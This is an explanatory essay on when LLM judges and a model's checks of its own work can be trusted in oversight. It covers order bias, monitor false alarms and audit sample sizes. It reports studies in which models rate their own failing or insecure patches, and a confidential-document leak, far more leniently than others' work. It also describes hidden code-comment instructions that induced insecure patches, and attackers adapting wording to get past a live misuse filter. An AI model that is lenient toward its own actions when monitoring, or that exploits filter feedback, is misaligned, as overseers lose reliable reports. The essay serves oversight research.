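A judge can pass every swap test and still be wrong, for instance by always choosing the longer answer. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, judges had to find the five best of 30 answers. Combining verdicts from both orders left the share they found at 61%, because it didn't remove their bias towards more elaborate answers. Adjusting for elaboration raised the share to 85%. But on a set of real summaries where longer ones tended to be better, the same kind of adjustment lowered the share found from 52% to 43%.

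Two further results show that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. On JudgeBench, order-aware training made Qwen3-32B one point more consistent than ordinary GRPO did, but two points less accurate. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used an OpenAI model to compare chatbot replies to users with different names. For some features of the replies, the model's labels were consistent with one another but marked differences that human raters did not see.

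Reordering also cannot help when all the answers contain the same error. The table compares these remedies with four from earlier sections: repeating the question, reviewing in a fresh session, gating and voting.

| Remedy | Order effect | Authorship effect | Wording effect | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, log-odds averaged | Cancels if constant | Remains | Remains | One per pair |
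| Both orders, reversals become ties | Reversed verdicts drop out | Remains | Remains | One per pair, plus the cost of settling ties |
| Order term in a statistical model | Average effect cancels | Remains unless labels also vary | Remains | A sample of reversed pairs |
| Shuffled lists | Smaller | Remains | Remains | One per added order |
| Order-aware training | Smaller, but large on hard pairs | Remains | Remains | None after training |
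| No author labels | Remains | Label effect goes, style remains | Remains | None |
| Question repeated after the review request | May be smaller | Remains | Somewhat smaller in some models | None |
| Review in a fresh session | Remains if answers are listed | Earlier turn is out of view | Remains | None if it replaces the original review |
| Gate before the review | Avoided when it skips the review | Avoided when it skips the review | Avoided when it skips the review | Fewer calls |
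| Majority vote by a program | None in a full count | None | No review request, but the question's wording still matters | One per added sample |

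## When can a model's check of its own work be trusted in oversight?

A model's check of its own work is safest when it only flags work for someone else to inspect, and when something outside the model determines whether the work is right. It is riskiest when the model can rewrite work that is already mostly correct, or when nobody reviews the work afterward.

Oversight already relies on models judging their own work. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise its own draft and then revises it. Coding agents review their own changes before anyone merges them. Researchers let models grade their own outputs in tests, and companies publish figures based on models' ratings.

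The volume of work makes it hard to avoid relying on models to check their own output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

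### Flagging an answer or replacing it

A check that only returns a verdict can fail by flagging good work (a *false alarm*) or by passing bad work (a *miss*). A check that replaces the answer is measured by its harm rate and recovery rate instead. Reitich treats the two kinds of check separately because a verdict doesn't change the answer. A judge that rejects a correct answer does no harm until someone acts on the rejection.

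Anthropic uses a verdict-only check to detect misuse. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, how urgently a person should review it, and why. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude Fable 5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The test compared Claude's verdicts with another model's, so a harmful conversation that both models overlooked would not count as a miss.

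When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the check flags 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags are right. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night. Grouping helps if false alarms are independent, because a harmless account with 100 conversations would then have only a 0.3% chance of collecting five or more flags. But one customer's conversations tend to be alike, so a harmless account may collect many false alarms for the same reason.

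Whether a check can be trusted also depends on how its verdicts are used. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested the check as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could learn from each block which wording to change. They get no such feedback when the verdicts are used in the background.

A check that replaces answers has difficulty breaking even when the pipeline is already accurate. At 99% initial accuracy, the multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) is 99. Out of 10,000 answers, a review with a harm rate of 1% makes 99 correct answers wrong, so it must repair 99 of the 100 wrong answers to break even.

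Flagging first can make a poor reviser tolerable. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate. Suppose a reviser sees only flagged answers, spoils a share *s* of the right ones it receives and repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones. Then

harm rate = *f* · *s*,

recovery rate = (1 − *m*) · *c*.

A bad reviser with *s* = 30% and *c* = 40% would spoil 2,970 right answers and repair 40 wrong ones if it revised all 10,000. With *f* = 1% and *m* = 22%, as in the misuse check, the check would flag 99 right answers and 78 wrong ones. If the reviser revised only those, it would spoil about 30 and repair about 31. A person who read the same 177 answers could repair up to 78 errors and would probably spoil few right answers.

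### Leniency towards one's own actions

These calculations depend on the miss rate, which can rise when the model judges its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, rate code patches and other actions in three formats. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second format, it appeared as the model's previous turn, before the user asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply.

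On real software problems, where a test suite determined which patches worked, a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one in 99% of pairs when the model rated them in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when the patch was in the previous turn and 89% when the model rated it in the same reply. Most of the rating inflation went to failing patches, where it does the most harm to monitoring.

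The effect was larger in some security tests. The researchers hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve the patches. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it had written that patch earlier in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Shifts towards greater severity were five to ten times rarer than shifts towards leniency. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the leniency.

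Khullar and colleagues then had models judge one another's code in the same formats. Models were lenient mostly toward their own code, so the layout of the conversation alone doesn't explain the leniency. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other systems' actions may never see the problem. In a set of 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, however, models were lenient even toward actions they had not generated.

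Telling a model in words that it had written the patch changed its average rating by less than about half a point out of ten. That range could still include an effect similar in size to the one in the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, where the label "your own selection" raised ratings by only 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

The easiest fix for a model's leniency toward its own actions is to copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. In Song's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing in a new conversation was not significantly better than reviewing once in the original. But Song had planted the errors, and the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found is strongest for errors the model makes itself.

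Checking in a new conversation also takes more computation. Anthropic's misuse check adds less than 2%, according to 凤凰网, because the model still has the processed conversation in memory. That check uses the follow-up format that Khullar and colleagues warn about, but the leniency may be smaller because the check mainly judges the user's request and Anthropic trained Claude for the task. The 78% figure can't confirm this, because it doesn't compare the same check inside and outside the conversation.

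### Models that grade themselves

Grading raises a similar problem, but a high self-grade may be deserved. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models that work with images and text grade every model's conversations, including their own. It then removed the effects of good work and of generous grading:

self-preference = grade − author's average − judge's average + overall average.

For example, a model might give itself 70 when all judges give it 60 on average, the grades it gives average 58 and the overall average is 50. Its self-preference would be 70 − 60 − 58 + 50, or 2 points. All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gained the most (12.9 points), and Ministral-3-8B gained the least (0.5). Self-grading therefore narrows the measured gap between weak and strong models. The choice of judge affected grades more than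 self-preference did, since the judges' average grades ranged from 40% to 72%.

Without such a correction, a comparison between two judges can mislead in either direction. In *StoryMI* (2026), GPT-5-Nano scored its own therapy dialogues lower than GLM-5 did on five of six qualities. Its scores were therefore not inflated relative to GLM-5's on those five, but GPT-5-Nano may be stricter with every model's dialogues. GLM-5's scores agreed better with human ratings on four of the six qualities.

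Human ratings are a better reference, and *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) used them for feedback on students' work. Compared with human experts, models scored their own feedback higher and teaching assistants' feedback lower. The study warns that another model may not be a neutral replacement if it was trained similarly. *PRIMEAPE* supports that concern. For most combinations of judge and quality it examined, the judge favoured replies from its own model family more than people or unrelated judges did.

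### The 26% estimate

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's research AI carries out. Claude "leads" 26% of it, meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's account of the method, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned a level of automation on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI.

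Here a model is judging what models like it have done, rather than choosing between two of its own answers. A large sample doesn't correct for a lenient rater. With 15,000 independent ratings, a figure of 26% would have a random error of about 0.7 points either way. But if the true share were 20% and the evaluator wrongly promoted 7.5% of the remaining tasks, the result would also be 26%, and rating more tasks would shrink the random error without correcting the figure.

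The trend is somewhat reassuring. If Anthropic used the same procedure in February, an evaluator that always promoted 7.5% of tasks would have reported at least 7.5% then, but the estimate was under 1%. Leniency toward only borderline tasks could still matter, because there may have been few of them in February and many by August. A team could test for this by having people rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

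METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access when it examined AI's role in Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore get a judgement from someone other than Claude or Anthropic, but can't retrace how METR reached it.

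### Many decisions, one bias

A fixed display order biases results the way a lenient rater does, because the errors all point in the same direction. Suppose software always lists the revised answer second, and the judge has an order term of only 0.2, which means it chooses the second of two evenly matched answers 55% of the time. Over 10,000 such pairs, the revised answer would win about 5,500 times. If the order were random, it would win about 5,000 times, and chance would rarely change that by more than 100. After about 400 comparisons, the bias from the fixed order would typically be statistically significant. A team could then conclude that revision improves the answers when the judge was only favoring the second position.

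Randomising the order stops the errors from accumulating on one side, so the total no longer favours whichever answer the software would otherwise put second. It doesn't make any single verdict more accurate.

Running the same model twice gives weak evidence for a related reason. What matters is how often the second pass would repeat a *wrong* answer:

odds of being right after agreement = odds before × (chance of repeating a right answer) / (chance of repeating a wrong one).

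On the mystery stories in Shen and Yao's experiment, Qwen3-8B repeated 62% of its wrong immediate answers after full reasoning. Even if it always repeated its right answers, agreement between the two answers would multiply the odds of being right by only 1/0.62, or about 1.6. That would raise a 90% chance of being right to 94%. A checker that accepted every right answer and 1% of wrong ones would multiply the odds by 100, raising the same 90% chance to 99.9%.

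### Evidence from outside the model

An early experiment tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words, marked the first mistake in each, and asked five models to find it. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 52.9%, but it was checking another model's work. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own solutions, reached 24.7% at most. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

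When Tyen and colleagues had models check solutions more carefully, with a separate, reasoned verdict on each step, the models more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none. If each step had a 3% chance of a false alarm, a flawless 12-step solution would have a 31% chance of at least one.

When the researchers supplied the true location of the mistake, PaLM 2's solutions improved on all five tasks, with little damage to answers that were already right. The model could fix many mistakes that it could not locate on its own. The location doesn't have to come from a person, since a small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a prompted large model did. The slightly earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 revised only its wrong answers, fits this result.

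Outside opinions are less dependable. Like any new information, they help if they are more reliable than the answer they might overturn. On 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by a Mistral model and had it solve each problem again. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming test, revision broke 28 of 357 programs that had already passed their unit tests, but it broke 100 when the reviser also saw material from another model.

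Unit tests provide a different kind of information because they run the code and check what it does. Their results don't depend on who wrote the program or how anyone phrased the request. The tests can still miss faults in behaviour they don't cover. If the model writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into each.

Proof checkers go furthest in removing the need to rely on a model's judgment of its own work. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called a kernel checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people compiled the proof and that several checkers accepted it, including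 some written by outside contributors in other programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel replayed all 175,187 modules without a rejection and that an independently written kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the kernels determined whether the proof passed, and others could repeat the checks. The kernels' agreement is strong evidence that the proof is valid, because separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug that lets the same false step through.

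A kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In this case, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two tools confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, someone still has to read the statement.

### An audit a team can run

Most work has no proof checker, so a team that relies on a model's self-review has to measure how reliable it is. For a random sample of real tasks, the team saves the first answer, the review and the second answer. It records separately any case where the software filled in a default or could not read a reply. The audit should use the model's own mistakes, because planted mistakes can hide the leniency described above.

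The team then varies one thing at a time, using the same first answers. It runs the usual review request, a more neutral version and one that favours keeping the answer. It also shows the model both answers in a new conversation, in random order and without author labels, and asks which is right. To measure what a second try achieves without any review, the team has the model answer again with the first answer hidden. The results are labelled by a test or by people who don't know which answer came first. The team reports harm and recovery for each condition, or false alarms and misses if the check only returns verdicts.

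To estimate a rate to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, the number of relevant answers is

*n* = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / *e*².

Estimating a harm rate near 3% to within one point takes an *n* of about 1,120 right answers, or 1,180 tasks at 95% initial accuracy. Those tasks would include only about 59 wrong answers, leaving a recovery rate near 50% uncertain by 13 points either way. Narrowing this to 5 points takes 384 wrong answers, or about 7,700 tasks.

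If the team only wants to know whether the review raises or lowers accuracy, it can save most of the labelling. Unchanged answers contribute nothing to the difference, so it needs labels only where the two answers differ. Suppose accuracy starts at 95%, the harm rate is 3% and the recovery rate is 40%. The review then spoils 2.85% of all answers and repairs 2%, a net loss of 0.85 points. For an 80% chance of detecting that loss, the team needs about

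(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0285 + 0.02) / 0.0085² ≈ 5,300 tasks.

In about 260 of these, the review changes whether the answer is right, and in up to 160 more it may replace one wrong answer with another. So people have to label at most about 420 pairs. To calculate the harm and recovery rates, the team also needs the initial accuracy, which it can estimate from a separate random sample.

The other checks need smaller samples. Detecting that a model picks the answer in one position 55% of the time takes about 800 pairs, with the order of the answers randomized within each pair. If the review changes none of *n* right answers to wrong ones, the harm rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so ruling out a harm rate above 0.5% takes 600 right answers with none made wrong.

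Reitich found that harm and recovery rates pooled over easy and hard arithmetic problems could give inaccurate predictions when the mix of problems changed, and that using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the average error. A team whose tasks vary in difficulty should record harm and recovery separately for each level of difficulty. It should also repeat the audit when it changes the model or the wording of the request.
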